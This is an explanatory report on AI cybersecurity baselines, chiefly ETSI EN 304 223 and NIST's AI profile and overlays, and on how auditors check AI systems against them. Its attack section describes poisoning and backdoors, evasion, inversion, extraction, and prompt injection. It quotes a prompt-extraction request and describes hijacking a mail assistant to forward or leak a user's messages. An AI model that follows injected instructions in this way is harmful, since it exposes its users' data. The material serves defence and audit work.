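# AI cybersecurity baselines and their use in auditing AI systems

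## Security baselines, audits and the attacks that are specific to AI

A cybersecurity baseline is a minimum set of security requirements that every system within its scope has to meet. Governments and standards bodies have long written baselines for ordinary computer systems, and since 2025 several have written them for artificial intelligence (AI). ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and information technology, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) on 8 December 2025. Its thirteen principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. It applies to systems that use deep neural networks, such as generative AI, but not to systems that academics build purely for research and don't plan to deploy. Auditors have begun to check AI systems against documents of this kind. To do so, they need some knowledge of how to assess a system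 against written requirements and of what can go wrong with AI systems that cannot go wrong with ordinary software.

A baseline differs from a risk assessment, which ETSI defines as the process of identifying, analysing and mitigating potential threats to an AI system. A risk assessment starts from one particular system and helps a firm decide which dangers to spend money on. Two firms with the same chatbot can reach different answers and both be right, since one may have connected the chatbot to its customers' bank details. A baseline settles some of those answers beforehand. This guards against a firm talking itself out of an inconvenient safeguard, but the minimum will be too low for some systems and needlessly high for others. The two overlap in practice. EN 304 223 includes evaluating threats and managing risks among its own principles, so a firm that never assessed its risks does not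 meet that baseline.

In standards, a management system is the set of policies, roles and review cycles that an organisation uses to manage a subject such as information security. It applies to the organisation rather than to any one product, so a company can have diligent managers, annual reviews and a well-kept risk register and still release an AI assistant that discloses users' files to strangers.

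Four general security documents recur in work on AI baselines. The international standard ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, and independent bodies certify organisations against it. SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a catalogue of technical and organisational safeguards, called controls, from which an organisation picks the ones it needs. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 lists desirable outcomes under six headings (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) and lets each organisation decide how to achieve them. A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on how a service provider, such as a cloud company, controls security and sometimes related matters such as confidentiality. Business customers often ask for one before they hand over data.

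NIST is extending SP 800-53 to AI through overlays, which are tailored sets of its controls with added guidance. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the agency renamed the project, previously titled "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems", on 20 October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Earlier documents keep the old terms.

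### How a requirement becomes a verdict

Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something meets specified requirements. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025, sets out the international vocabulary. *European Standards and conformity assessment*, guidance for standards writers from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), divides the process into five functions: selection, determination, review, decision and attestation.

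Suppose a firm is subject to a requirement that only named staff may change the training data for its customer-service model. In selection, the assessor plans which models and months to examine and how many change records to sample. In determination, the assessor gathers evidence by reading the access list, comparing the sampled changes with it and perhaps trying to alter a file from an account that should lack permission. Review means judging the evidence, for instance whether twenty records out of nine thousand are enough and whether the log could have missed anything. The decision is whether the firm conforms to the requirement, and the attestation that follows is the statement of conformity for outsiders to read. Separating these stages is useful in a dispute because a firm may object to the sample, the test or the judgement, and each objection calls for a different remedy.

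How hard a requirement is to audit depends on its wording. CEN gives "2 m ± 5 cm" as an example of a detailed requirement and "safe" as an example of a general one. The ninth principle of EN 304 223, "Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation", is much closer to the general kind, and much of an AI auditor's difficulty comes from deciding what "appropriate" means.

A product can be assessed by its manufacturer or supplier, by a user or purchaser, or by an independent body. The supplier knows the product best but has the most to gain from a pass. A customer is concerned with its own use and sees only as much as the contract allows. An independent body has no stake in the product, although the firm being assessed usually pays for the work. CEN's policy is that a standard must work for all three, so its drafters have to put any rule about who does the assessing in a separate document. ETSI has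 likewise put its guidance on assessing AI systems against EN 304 223 in a companion specification, TS 104 216. Certification is by definition done by a third party, so a supplier can declare that its AI system conforms but cannot certify it. Accreditation is the formal recognition that a certifier is competent to do this work.

### Audits, evaluations and red-team exercises

An audit is a systematic, documented check of evidence against stated criteria by someone independent of the work checked. A company's internal auditors can therefore qualify if they did not help build the system. CEN lists auditing, testing, inspection and certification among the activities of conformity assessment.

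A model evaluation measures how a model behaves on a set of inputs. AgentDojo, a public evaluation tool, tests AI agents, which are programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions. It measures how vulnerable they are to hostile text in the data their tools return. An evaluation typically produces a score, but deciding whether that score is good enough requires a threshold, and few baselines set one.

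A red-team exercise is less orderly. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST report also known as AI 100-2 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines red teaming as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. The testers have no checklist. They try whatever might work and report the holes they find. The system has at least as many holes as they report, and if they find none, the reason may be the short time they had to test rather than the system's security.

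An auditor can use both as evidence. Without attacking anything, the auditor can learn whether a red team existed, what access it had, and what happened to its findings. The date of the tests also matters. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations capture a model's weaknesses at one moment, that new attacks or later changes to the model can overturn the result, and that testers may miss what an attacker with "more time, resourcing, or luck" would find. If a developer updated a model in June, a test report from March describes a version that is no longer in use.

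Machine-learning researchers use "privacy auditing" to mean attacking a training method to measure how much private data leaks, often by planting artificial records in the training data and looking for them in the output. By the definitions above, this is an evaluation rather than an audit.

### The attacks that ordinary software standards did not foresee

Vassilev and colleagues provide the vocabulary that most of the field uses for attacks on AI. They separate predictive AI, such as a spam filter, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They classify attacks by whether the attacker aims to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong results, or obtain private information. For generative AI they add misuse, where the attacker tries to make the system do something its owner has blocked. The taxonomy excludes attacks on the platforms that AI runs on, because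 ordinary cybersecurity already covers them. An example is stealing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from a badly protected server.

The March 2025 edition of Vassilev and colleagues was still the latest on NIST's site in November 2026. EN 304 223 still cites the 2023 edition, which is a minor problem if an auditor and a developer look up the same term in different editions and find different entries.

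**Data poisoning** is the planting of malicious data in training sets to change how a model behaves. In 2016 Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay that updated itself from its conversations. Users fed it malicious messages, and Microsoft took it down within a day. A backdoor is a less visible form of poisoning. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and gives them a false label, so the model learns to connect the patch with the label and misreads any image that carries the patch. The model can still work normally on clean images, so a standard accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor. Attackers have many opportunities to poison data because developers of big models collect it from all over the internet. Some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

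**Evasion** happens after training. The attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it, though a person would not be fooled. Researchers have caused a classifier to misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. An attacker with full knowledge of a model can calculate which small change to the input will change its output. An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the results typically needs fewer than a thousand tries with recent methods. Real attackers may use simpler techniques. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images. An auditor who asks only about sophisticated attacks would miss these simpler ones.

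**Model inversion and membership inference** both target the training data. ETSI defines model inversion as inferring sensitive information about the training data by analysing a model's outputs. For example, an attacker might use a face-recognition lock's responses to build a portrait resembling an employee. Vassilev and colleagues more cautiously say that inversion produces images similar to those in the training set but cannot directly recover the originals. Membership inference reveals only whether a particular record was in the training set, but that can be enough to do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on patients in a study of a rare disease, anyone who can show that your record was in the set has learned your diagnosis. The simplest method works because training lowers a model's error on the records it has seen. The attacker measures the error on your record and compares it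 with a threshold, such as the average error on training records. If the error is below the threshold, your record was probably in the training set.

**Model extraction** is an attack on a model that a cloud provider keeps secret while selling its predictions. A customer sends the model many queries and uses the answers to build a substitute that differs internally from the original but performs about as well on the task. The attacker can also study the substitute to prepare other kinds of attack, which can be stronger when the attacker knows a model's weights and architecture. Providers can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues note that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get around these measures.

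**Direct prompt injection** affects only models that take instructions in ordinary language. The operator of a chatbot usually gives it standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the user does not see. In a direct injection, the user types text that overrides them. An injection meant to get past the restrictions on what a model may produce is usually called a jailbreak. Injections can also be used to steal hidden prompts. Researchers found that a few fixed requests, including "Repeat all sentences in our conversation", were enough to extract more than 60% of the prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

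In **indirect prompt injection**, an attacker who never interacts with the system hides instructions in material it will read, such as a web page, a document or an email. For example, a stranger might send you an email containing an instruction to forward certain messages to their address, and an assistant built into your mail program may follow it when summarising your inbox. Researchers have also described a version that spreads by telling the assistant to send similar messages to everyone in the contact list. The victim is usually the user, who did nothing wrong and may never find out.

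### Why a patch often leaves the weakness in place

A vulnerability in ordinary software can usually be traced to specific code, which the vendor replaces, and an auditor can check that the new version is running. Indirect prompt injection cannot be fixed this way because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a command in an email arrives in the same form as a command from the user. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, but no equivalent is known for language models. Developers can train a model to trust some sources less than others, or mark off untrusted text with special formatting, which makes attacks succeed less often but does not eliminate them.

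Poisoning damages a model's weights, which nobody can read the way they read source code, and researchers have built backdoors that survive both fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and safety training. The best-known defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and teach it the right answers, but this usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs. Differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any single training record, protects against membership inference with a similar loss of accuracy, but it does nothing against model extraction.

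Parts of modern cryptography have formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but the widely used machine-learning algorithms have none. Developers adopt defences because they seem to work, and such defences have a poor record. One group of researchers designed attacks for 13 published defences against evasion and got past all of them. There is also a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it, so training that makes the behaviour rarer does not remove it. However, the result does not tell an attacker how to find that prompt. Vassilev and colleagues therefore still see a use for adversarial testing before release, which can block many routes of attack and make an attack take more effort than it is worth.

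Beyond testing, they suggest designing the rest of the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes do what an attacker wants. A developer can split the work between models with different permissions, or let a model access untrustworthy sources only through a narrow, well-defined interface. An auditor can inspect these measures. A mail assistant that needs the user's approval to send anything can still be fooled by the hostile email, but it can no longer send out stolen messages without that approval. The messages may still leak in other ways, since researchers have made models pass on a user's data by including it in a request to a web address that the attacker controls.

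## What the European baseline standard EN 304 223 requires

### From a British code to a European standard

EN 304 223 grew out of British government policy. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued guidelines on developing AI systems securely. In May 2024 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology proposed a voluntary code of practice that built on those guidelines. The department planned to submit the code to a standards body as the basis of a global standard, and invited comments until 9 August.

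The department received 123 responses. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that 80% of the 116 respondents who answered the question supported the plan. Among the 11% who opposed it, some thought another standard unnecessary and others wanted the requirements to be compulsory immediately. The department made several changes in response to the comments. It added a thirteenth principle to the draft, on what happens to data and models when an organisation transfers or retires them. It also replaced the term "data controllers", which already has a meaning in data protection law, with "data custodians".

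The department had also asked whether the draft was detailed enough. Of 107 respondents, 45% thought so, 32% did not and 23% did not know. The most frequent comment from both sides was a request for more detail. The UK government called the 45% a majority, although it was less than half, and kept the provisions general because "we did not want to make it prescriptive". It put the detail into a separate implementation guide. Much of the difficulty that auditors have with the European text comes from this decision, because ETSI adopted the provisions almost unchanged.

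The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025. It took the code to ETSI because industry has a large role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI published the text that April as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles and 72 trackable items (ETSI, 2025). The same text became a European Standard, EN 304 223, after an approval procedure that ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025.

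The change of status matters mainly for national standards bodies. They had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223 as a national standard and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. The Estonian version has been valid since 31 December 2025, and the AI Standards Hub, an online catalogue, records a Spanish endorsement in January 2026. Adoption does not make the standard compulsory, and its Estonian catalogue entry lists no related directive or regulation.

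The British government promised to revise its Code to match the standard ETSI produced. In January 2026 the trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that the update would come soon. On 19 May 2026 the web page for the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) still listed no changes since publication. The delay has had little practical effect so far, since both documents contain the same 72 provisions in nearly the same words. The main differences are in the definitions. For example, EN 304 223 also counts firms that only maintain a deployed AI system as System Operators, and it explains how its roles relate to those in the EU's AI Act.

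### Who has to do what

In both documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. EN 304 223 is voluntary, but a firm that claims to conform has to meet every "shall" that applies to it. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should".

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) describes recommendations as provisions that organisations follow unless they are not appropriate, for instance because of the type of model. An auditor can reasonably ask a firm why it skipped a recommendation, but the text gives no basis for failing the firm over it.

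The standard defines five groups and assigns duties to four of them. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System Operators deploy it or keep it running. Data Custodians control data permissions and data integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and their only duty is to help protect sensitive data from unauthorised access. Affected Entities are people and technologies that the system affects only indirectly, and they have no duties.

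One organisation can hold several roles. Suppose a small retailer builds a shopping chatbot on a model rented from a large AI company. The AI company is a Developer because it made the model. The retailer is also a Developer because it built a system around the model, and a System Operator because it runs that system for customers. If the retailer also decides which sales records the chatbot may read, it is a Data Custodian. An auditor therefore has to establish the roles first, or the retailer may attribute its own duties to the AI company.

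The table below shows how the provisions are distributed across the phases and principles. D stands for Developers, O for System Operators and C for Data Custodians. The last column lists only records that a "shall" provision requires, so where the entry is "none named", the auditor has to work out what evidence to request.

| Phase | Principle | Mainly for | Provisions with a "shall" | Record called for |
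|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | D, O, C | 4 of 5 | none named |
| Design | 2. Design for security | D, O | 8 of 9 | assessment of need and risks; audit trail for models, datasets and prompts |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | D, O | 5 of 7 | notice of threats the Developer cannot resolve |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | D, O | 1 of 5 | none named |
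| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | D, O, C | 6 of 7 | inventory of assets; disaster recovery plan |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | D, O | 5 of 6 | public policy on reporting vulnerabilities; incident and recovery plans |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | D, O, C | 6 of 6 | written justification for poorly documented components |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | D | 3 of 6 | audit trail of the design; hashes; origin of public training data |
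| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | D, O | 2 of 6 | none named |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users | not stated | 4 of 5 | explanation of data use; guidance for users |
| Maintenance | 11. Update, patch and mitigate | D, O | 2 of 4 | notice of updates; contingency plans |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | D, O | 1 of 4 | log of system and user actions |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | D, O | 2 of 2 | none named |

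EN 304 223 concentrates its requirements before release. In the design and development phases, 40 of 57 provisions contain a "shall", but only three of eight do in the maintenance phase, even though outsiders can attack the system then.

### Secure design

Principle 1 requires an organisation's security training to cover AI, fit the staff's different jobs and keep up with new threats. Developers also need training in secure coding for AI. A training register and a dated syllabus would be natural evidence, though ETSI does not specifically ask for either.

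Under Principle 2, a firm deciding whether to create an AI system must document the problem the system is meant to solve, the security risks it brings and how the firm plans to reduce them. Developers must then keep an audit trail covering the system's models, datasets and prompts. For systems with strict compliance needs, ETSI suggests storing logs so that entries cannot be changed once written, which prevents an insider from altering the record before an investigation. Firms must check outside components and providers before using them. The standard recommends, but does not require, that they make sure an outside provider also follows it.

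Provision 5.1.2-6 matters most for AI agents. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, ETSI requires that its permissions "are only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". The retailer's chatbot may need to look up a customer's order. If it can also issue refunds, the retailer has to show that customers need it to. The guide recommends listing every connection with its permissions and asking a security specialist what harm the chatbot could do with them. It also recommends examining what happens if the system uses its connections in the wrong order or for an unintended purpose. An auditor can test this provision well because permissions are settings in a computer system, so the auditor can check whether the chatbot's account is able to issue refunds.

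Principle 3 requires Developers and System Operators to analyse threats and manage the risks, and to do so again whenever someone adds or changes a configuration option. The analysis is mandatory ("shall"), but ETSI says only that threat modelling "should" address attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. A developer could cover stolen passwords in its threat model, leave out poisoning, and still argue that it met the requirement. An auditor who disagrees would have to rely on the broader duty to manage the system's risks.

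EN 304 223 requires System Operators to apply controls to the risks they find, but lets them take cost and their "corporate risk tolerance" into account. Two operators with the same risk can therefore make different choices and both conform, whereas a baseline usually settles such questions in advance.

The duty to disclose unresolved threats is firmer. System Operators must be told of any security threat that a Developer cannot resolve, and they must then tell End-users. Since developers cannot fully remove weaknesses such as indirect prompt injection, this provision should apply to almost every product built on a language model. A System Operator that has never received such a notice from its supplier, or never sent one to its users, has probably missed a requirement.

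Principle 4 covers human oversight, and most of its provisions are recommendations. Developers "should" build in the means for people to oversee the system and make its outputs easy for them to judge. The one requirement applies only if a firm names human oversight as one of its controls against a risk. The firm must then build, check and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work. For example, if a bank claims that its staff review every transaction its fraud model blocks, it needs a system that sends those transactions to staff and lets them reverse the decision.

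### Secure development

Principle 5 requires an inventory of assets and their interdependencies. For an AI system, the assets include models, datasets and prompts, which many firms do not yet track as carefully as laptops. Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians also need version control tools so that they know which model was running on a given day. System Operators must adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. The standard only recommends being able to restore a "known good state", which is surprising because a recovery plan is of little use after a poisoning attack if there is no clean version to restore.

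ETSI requires Developers to put "proportionate protections in place" where model weights or training data could be confidential. Beyond the word "proportionate", the standard contains almost no guidance on how well a company must guard its weights. The same requirement covers a hobbyist's small classifier and a model that cost hundreds of millions to train, so the auditor has to decide what protections each needs.

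Principle 6 covers infrastructure. Developers that sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which other programs send it requests, have to limit attacks through the API, for instance by capping the rate of requests. They also have to do their training and tuning in separate environments with minimal permissions, and keep non-public training data only there. Developers and System Operators have to publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and write, test and maintain plans for handling AI incidents and recovering from them. Auditors can check for testing, since an untested plan does not meet the provision.

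Principle 7 covers a firm's supply chain, and all six of its provisions are requirements. A System Operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model has to justify the choice in writing, for example by showing that no other supplier existed. The operator also needs extra safeguards and a risk assessment, and has to share the documentation with its users. In the guide's example, a fraud-detection company first tries such a model on low-risk cases, watches it closely, and hires former members of the team that built it to help with the testing.

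Provision 5.2.3-3 requires a Developer or System Operator that plans to use an already released model to "re-run evaluations" on it. The sensible purpose is to stop firms from relying on a supplier's own scores. For the chatbot scenario, however, the guide advises either consulting external evaluations of the provider or conducting independent tests, and consulting someone else's results is not re-running an evaluation. Auditors should follow the provision, because it is a requirement and the guide's examples are optional. Small firms will find this harder than the guide suggests, and neither document specifies which evaluations are enough.

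Principle 8 applies only to Developers and produces the best evidence. Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires them to "release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. A customer who downloads a model can calculate its hash and compare it with the published one. If they match, nobody has altered the file since the developer published the hash. The check cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in the model, because the published hash would match the file containing the backdoor. A retailer that only sends requests to someone else's model has no file to check, and the guide marks this provision "not applicable" to its chatbot.

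Developers have to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends recording at least "the URL of the scraped page, and the date/time the data was obtained". The date matters because websites can change owners. If researchers discover that an attacker bought a domain in June and filled it with malicious text, a developer that copied a page from it in March is unaffected, but one that copied the page in July is at risk. A developer whose records contain only "collected from the public web" cannot tell whether it is at risk. It could still claim to conform, because the web address and date are only recommended, but an auditor could object that so vague a record does not document where the data came from.

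Principle 9 covers testing. Provision 5.2.5-1 requires everything that Developers release to System Operators or End-users to have been "tested as part of a security assessment process". System Operators must test the system again before they deploy it, with the Developers' support. The remaining four provisions are recommendations. Developers and System Operators should use independent testers with the right skills, but because this is not mandatory, a company can conform with its own staff as the only testers. Developers should also share the findings and check that outputs do not let anyone reconstruct the training data or gain unintended influence over the system.

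The chatbot in the guide accepts PDF files from users, and the guide suggests testing whether instructions hidden in a PDF can take control of it, which is a form of indirect prompt injection. The guide bases the choice of tests on the threat model, so a weak threat model leads to weak tests. An auditor who finds that a test report omits indirect prompt injection should check the threat model next, since the omission may have started there.

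### From deployment to disposal

Principle 10 mostly concerns what users need to know. System Operators must tell users where and how the system uses, accesses and stores their data, including whether the data is used for retraining. They must also provide guidance on the system's limits and likely failures, and tell users about updates that affect security. The standard does not require firms to report an incident to an authority or to the affected users. It recommends, but does not require, that firms support people during and after an incident and agree in contracts how they will do so.

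Principle 11 requires Developers to supply security updates "where possible" and System Operators to deliver them to End-users. Where no update can solve the problem, which is common with AI, Developers need other ways to reduce the risk and plans for using them. The standard recommends that they treat a major update as a new version and test it again. An auditor could argue that a large, untested update is more than a missed recommendation, because the Developer has released the updated model and the testing requirement in 5.2.5-1 therefore arguably applies to it. Any changed configuration option also triggers the duty to review threats. For systems that change constantly, ETSI (2026) has published a separate method of continuous assessment, TS 104 008.

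Principle 12 is the clearest example of the standard requiring a record that nobody has to read. Under provision 5.4.2-1, System Operators shall "log system and user actions", so that they can investigate incidents, fix vulnerabilities and show that they comply. Analysing the logs for security breaches or strange behaviour is only recommended, as is monitoring the model's performance over time, so an operator that stores every conversation and never looks at one meets the principle's only requirement. ETSI also sets no period for keeping the logs and doesn't list what each entry must contain. If an operator deletes its logs after a week, a customer who discovers in the second week that the chatbot leaked an address will find no record of it.

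Both provisions of the last principle are requirements. A firm that retires a model or system has to involve the Data Custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. A firm that decides to "transfer or share ownership" of a model or its training data also has to involve the Data Custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". This makes sense if the firm sells the model and then deletes its own copy, but not if two firms agree to share a model, because both mean to keep it. An auditor would have to judge a shared model by the provision's stated aim, which is to stop security problems from passing from one AI system to another.

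### Requirements without a pass mark

None of the 72 provisions sets a numerical target. The best example is provision 5.1.2-2, which requires firms in either role to design and build their AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", unexpected inputs and system failures. No language model meets this requirement if it is read literally, because none reliably withstands prompt injection. ETSI notes in Principle 3 that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems whatever controls a firm applies.

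The alternative is to read the provision as a duty to design with attacks in mind, which is the guide's approach. The guide recommends a threat model, documented controls and a test case for each control, but gives no figure for how many attacks the system should stop. Firms can meet this duty, but it protects users less than "withstand" implies. A firm could model the threats, add a filter, measure that the filter stops a third of the attacks, and have a complete file to show the auditor.

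Suppose the same firm then releases the product. It has met the testing provision, whatever the results. The limit on the firm is its duty to disclose. It has found a threat it cannot resolve, so it must tell the System Operators, who must tell the End-users. For weaknesses that nobody can fix, ETSI in effect relies on informed customers where another standard might set a threshold. This works for a bank with its own security staff, but a person using a free chatbot is unlikely to read the notice or know what to do about it.

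Softer terms in the ETSI standard, such as a "thorough" assessment, a "comprehensive" inventory and "accessible" guidance, raise the same problem on a smaller scale. The guide makes some of these terms more specific. It takes "regularly" to mean anything from continuously for high-risk systems to once a year for low-risk ones. The standard requires System Operators to tell users before updating a model, and the guide proposes at least a month's notice. An auditor can use these figures as a starting point, but a firm that gives two weeks' notice for a good reason has still met the standard.

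### What the scope leaves out

The exemption for academic research applies only while nobody plans to deploy the system. If a university later decides to use a research model in its admissions office, the exemption ends, and the university may have no record of where the training data came from.

It is less clear whether the standard covers simpler techniques. The scope clause includes systems with deep neural networks but does not mention older methods such as decision trees, which banks still use to score loans. The definition of an AI system is broad enough to cover these methods, since it includes any engineered system that produces predictions or decisions for goals that people have set. Before an audit starts, the firm and its auditor should agree in writing on whether the standard applies to such systems.

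Resellers are another gap. According to a table of typical cases in the British Code, a firm that sells models without helping to develop or deploy them is probably out of scope. ETSI left the table out, but the definitions lead to the same result, because such a firm does not create, adapt, deploy or maintain anything. A customer who buys a model through a reseller may therefore have to go back to the original developer for hashes, test results and warnings.

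The introduction to EN 304 223 lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software, but no provision mentions it or AI agents. General duties on permissions, threat analysis and testing cover both, so an agent that anyone can hijack by email may still fail an audit, but the auditor will have to base the finding on several broad provisions. The standard also has no tiers, so the council's planning chatbot and the hospital's health-advice chatbot, both examples in the guide, face the same 49 requirements.

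### The companion documents

ETSI published the guide in May 2025 for the earlier technical specification, and some of the provisions it quotes differ slightly from the wording of EN 304 223, so an auditor should quote from the standard. The guide covers four hypothetical cases: a chatbot on a rented model, a fraud detector, a company that sells access to its own large model, and a small organisation that releases an open model. Its advice depends on the size of the team. For example, the small organisation doesn't need a formal risk framework and can describe its risk assessments on a wiki page. The examples are optional, and the guide doesn't cover how to verify conformity. ETSI left that to TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK.

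ETSI published *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033) in May 2026. It is for designers of the hardware and basic software on which AI runs, in data centres or in smaller installations near users. Its requirements are more concrete than those of EN 304 223. Manufacturers must disable external physical interfaces such as debugging ports, and nobody may log in remotely with full administrator rights. The platform must verify its own software at startup. When several customers share an AI chip, none may access another's data or use resources reserved for another. An auditor can check each of these requirements on the machine itself.

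One annex to the specification matches these requirements to provisions of EN 304 223. For the duty to "withstand" attacks, for example, it lists network traffic monitoring, intruder detection and a service that looks for attempts to extract sensitive data through a model's answers. The guide lists threat models and test cases for the same duty. Both kinds of evidence are useful, but a firm could produce either one without the other. ETSI labels the annex normative, meaning binding, but uses "should" in nearly every line. A platform can therefore conform to TS 104 033 without bringing its users closer to conforming to EN 304 223. The annex also has no entries for testing, staff training or software updates, which remain the responsibility of the people who build and run the AI system.

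The specification also describes an AI bill of materials, a record of the datasets, earlier models and other parts that went into a model. It can serve as evidence for the inventory and the audit trail. ETSI warns that attackers can also use the record to choose which parts to study for weaknesses, and that they may falsify it to mislead its users. ETSI suggests splitting it into a public part and a private part, with strict access control on the private part. An auditor who sees only the public part should find out what the firm has withheld.

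A further report, TR 104 159, is meant to apply the principles to generative AI. In January 2026 ETSI (2026) called it "upcoming" and promised "more prescriptive specifications for this domain where necessary". In June 2026 the AI Standards Hub still described it in the future tense, under the title *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI*. Its planned subjects include confidentiality, deepfakes, disinformation and copyright. Most of these go beyond the security of the AI system itself, because a person can make a deepfake with a secure model.

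## How NIST adds AI to its existing security framework and controls

NIST is extending two documents that many organisations already use, the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and the SP 800-53 catalogue of controls, whereas ETSI wrote a new standard for AI. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview*, security staff told the agency that AI brings some new risks, but asked it to build on existing practice and "not reinvent the wheel". The Cybersecurity Framework is voluntary. US federal agencies have to use SP 800-53 for their own systems, while other organisations use it by choice or because a contract requires it.

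NIST is writing a profile of the framework that goes through its outcomes one by one and describes what AI changes. It is also writing overlays for the control catalogue, each covering a particular kind of AI system. A firm that screens job applications with a predictive model could use the profile to decide which security outcomes to aim for and an overlay to choose the controls.

### The profile keeps the outcomes and adds notes

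The Cybersecurity Framework divides its six headings into categories, and the categories into 106 subcategories, each of which describes one outcome. In PR.AA-01, for example, the outcome is that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its authorised users, services and hardware. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) keeps all 106 outcomes and adds notes on AI beside them. NIST published the profile as a preliminary draft, IR 8596, in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026.

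The notes fall into three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, which for the recruiting firm means the screening model, its data and its suppliers. "Defend" covers using AI in the firm's security work, such as sorting thousands of alerts. "Thwart" covers attackers who use AI, for instance to imitate a manager's voice on the phone. An auditor of one AI system will mostly need the Secure column, and also the Defend column if the system is a security tool.

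Megas and colleagues deliberately leave "AI" undefined. Their examples include decision trees, expert systems and search algorithms as well as large language models. The profile therefore clearly covers a bank's decision tree for scoring loans, though it is uncertain whether EN 304 223 does.

The draft proposes a priority for each outcome and focus area. Priority 1 outcomes are the most critical, and a firm should typically address them first, followed by priority 2 outcomes. Priority 3, which the draft calls "foundational", marks outcomes that are important but less urgent. The three rows below are shortened. The first two come from the draft, and the third comes from the slides of NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), where it was the example for a discussion of the priorities.

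| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-05: the organisation understands and communicates which services it depends on | **1.** Identify the business outcomes that rely on AI. Teach users how to recognise its mistakes and what to do about them. | **2.** Identify the defences that rely on AI. Use human checks and confidence thresholds before acting on its output. | **3.** Standard cybersecurity practices apply. |
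| GV.RM-02: the organisation sets and maintains statements of how much risk it accepts | **2.** Add risks specific to AI to the formal statements and update them regularly. | **2.** The same as for Secure. | **1.** New AI-enabled attacks may call for new recommendations on risk tolerance. |
| PR.AA-01: the organisation manages identities and credentials | **1.** AI systems may need accounts of their own, so that staff can trace actions to them. | **2.** Give defensive AI agents unique identities. AI can also flag unusual logins. | **1.** Standard cybersecurity practices apply, because AI makes it easier for attackers to obtain credentials. |

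The notes are more useful to an auditor than the numbers. For example, under PR.AA-01, the recruiting firm should be able to show that the screening model has its own account and that the log distinguishes the model's rejections from a recruiter's. If they share an account, nobody can tell afterwards whether the model or a recruiter rejected a candidate.

Each row also lists documents that may help, including controls from SP 800-53 (14 of them for PR.AA-01). NIST copied these lists of controls from an existing table that matches the framework to SP 800-53, so the same 14 would appear for a payroll system. The other references, from security projects such as OWASP and ATLAS, are more specific to AI, but much of the draft's Thwart column has only a note that references are still to come.

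The profile sets no requirements. Megas and colleagues call the choice of priorities "a subjective exercise" based on expert judgement and observations in the field, and they let each organisation raise or lower them. They intend the outcomes to support security assessments. Under the framework, an organisation usually describes its current and target security, then plans how to close the gap. An auditor can check whether the description is true and whether the organisation followed its plan, but the profile gives no basis for failing an organisation that set a low target.

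### What commenters objected to

NIST received more than 1,400 comments in 144 submissions, and over half were technical comments on individual outcomes. Many of the others were about the priorities. Commenters found the terms and the method unclear and did not understand why one outcome could have different priorities in different columns.

PR.AA-01 has the highest priority in the Thwart column, with only a note that standard practices apply. Attackers who use AI can make ordinary password security more urgent without changing how a firm does it. The priority number therefore does not measure how much AI changes the outcome.

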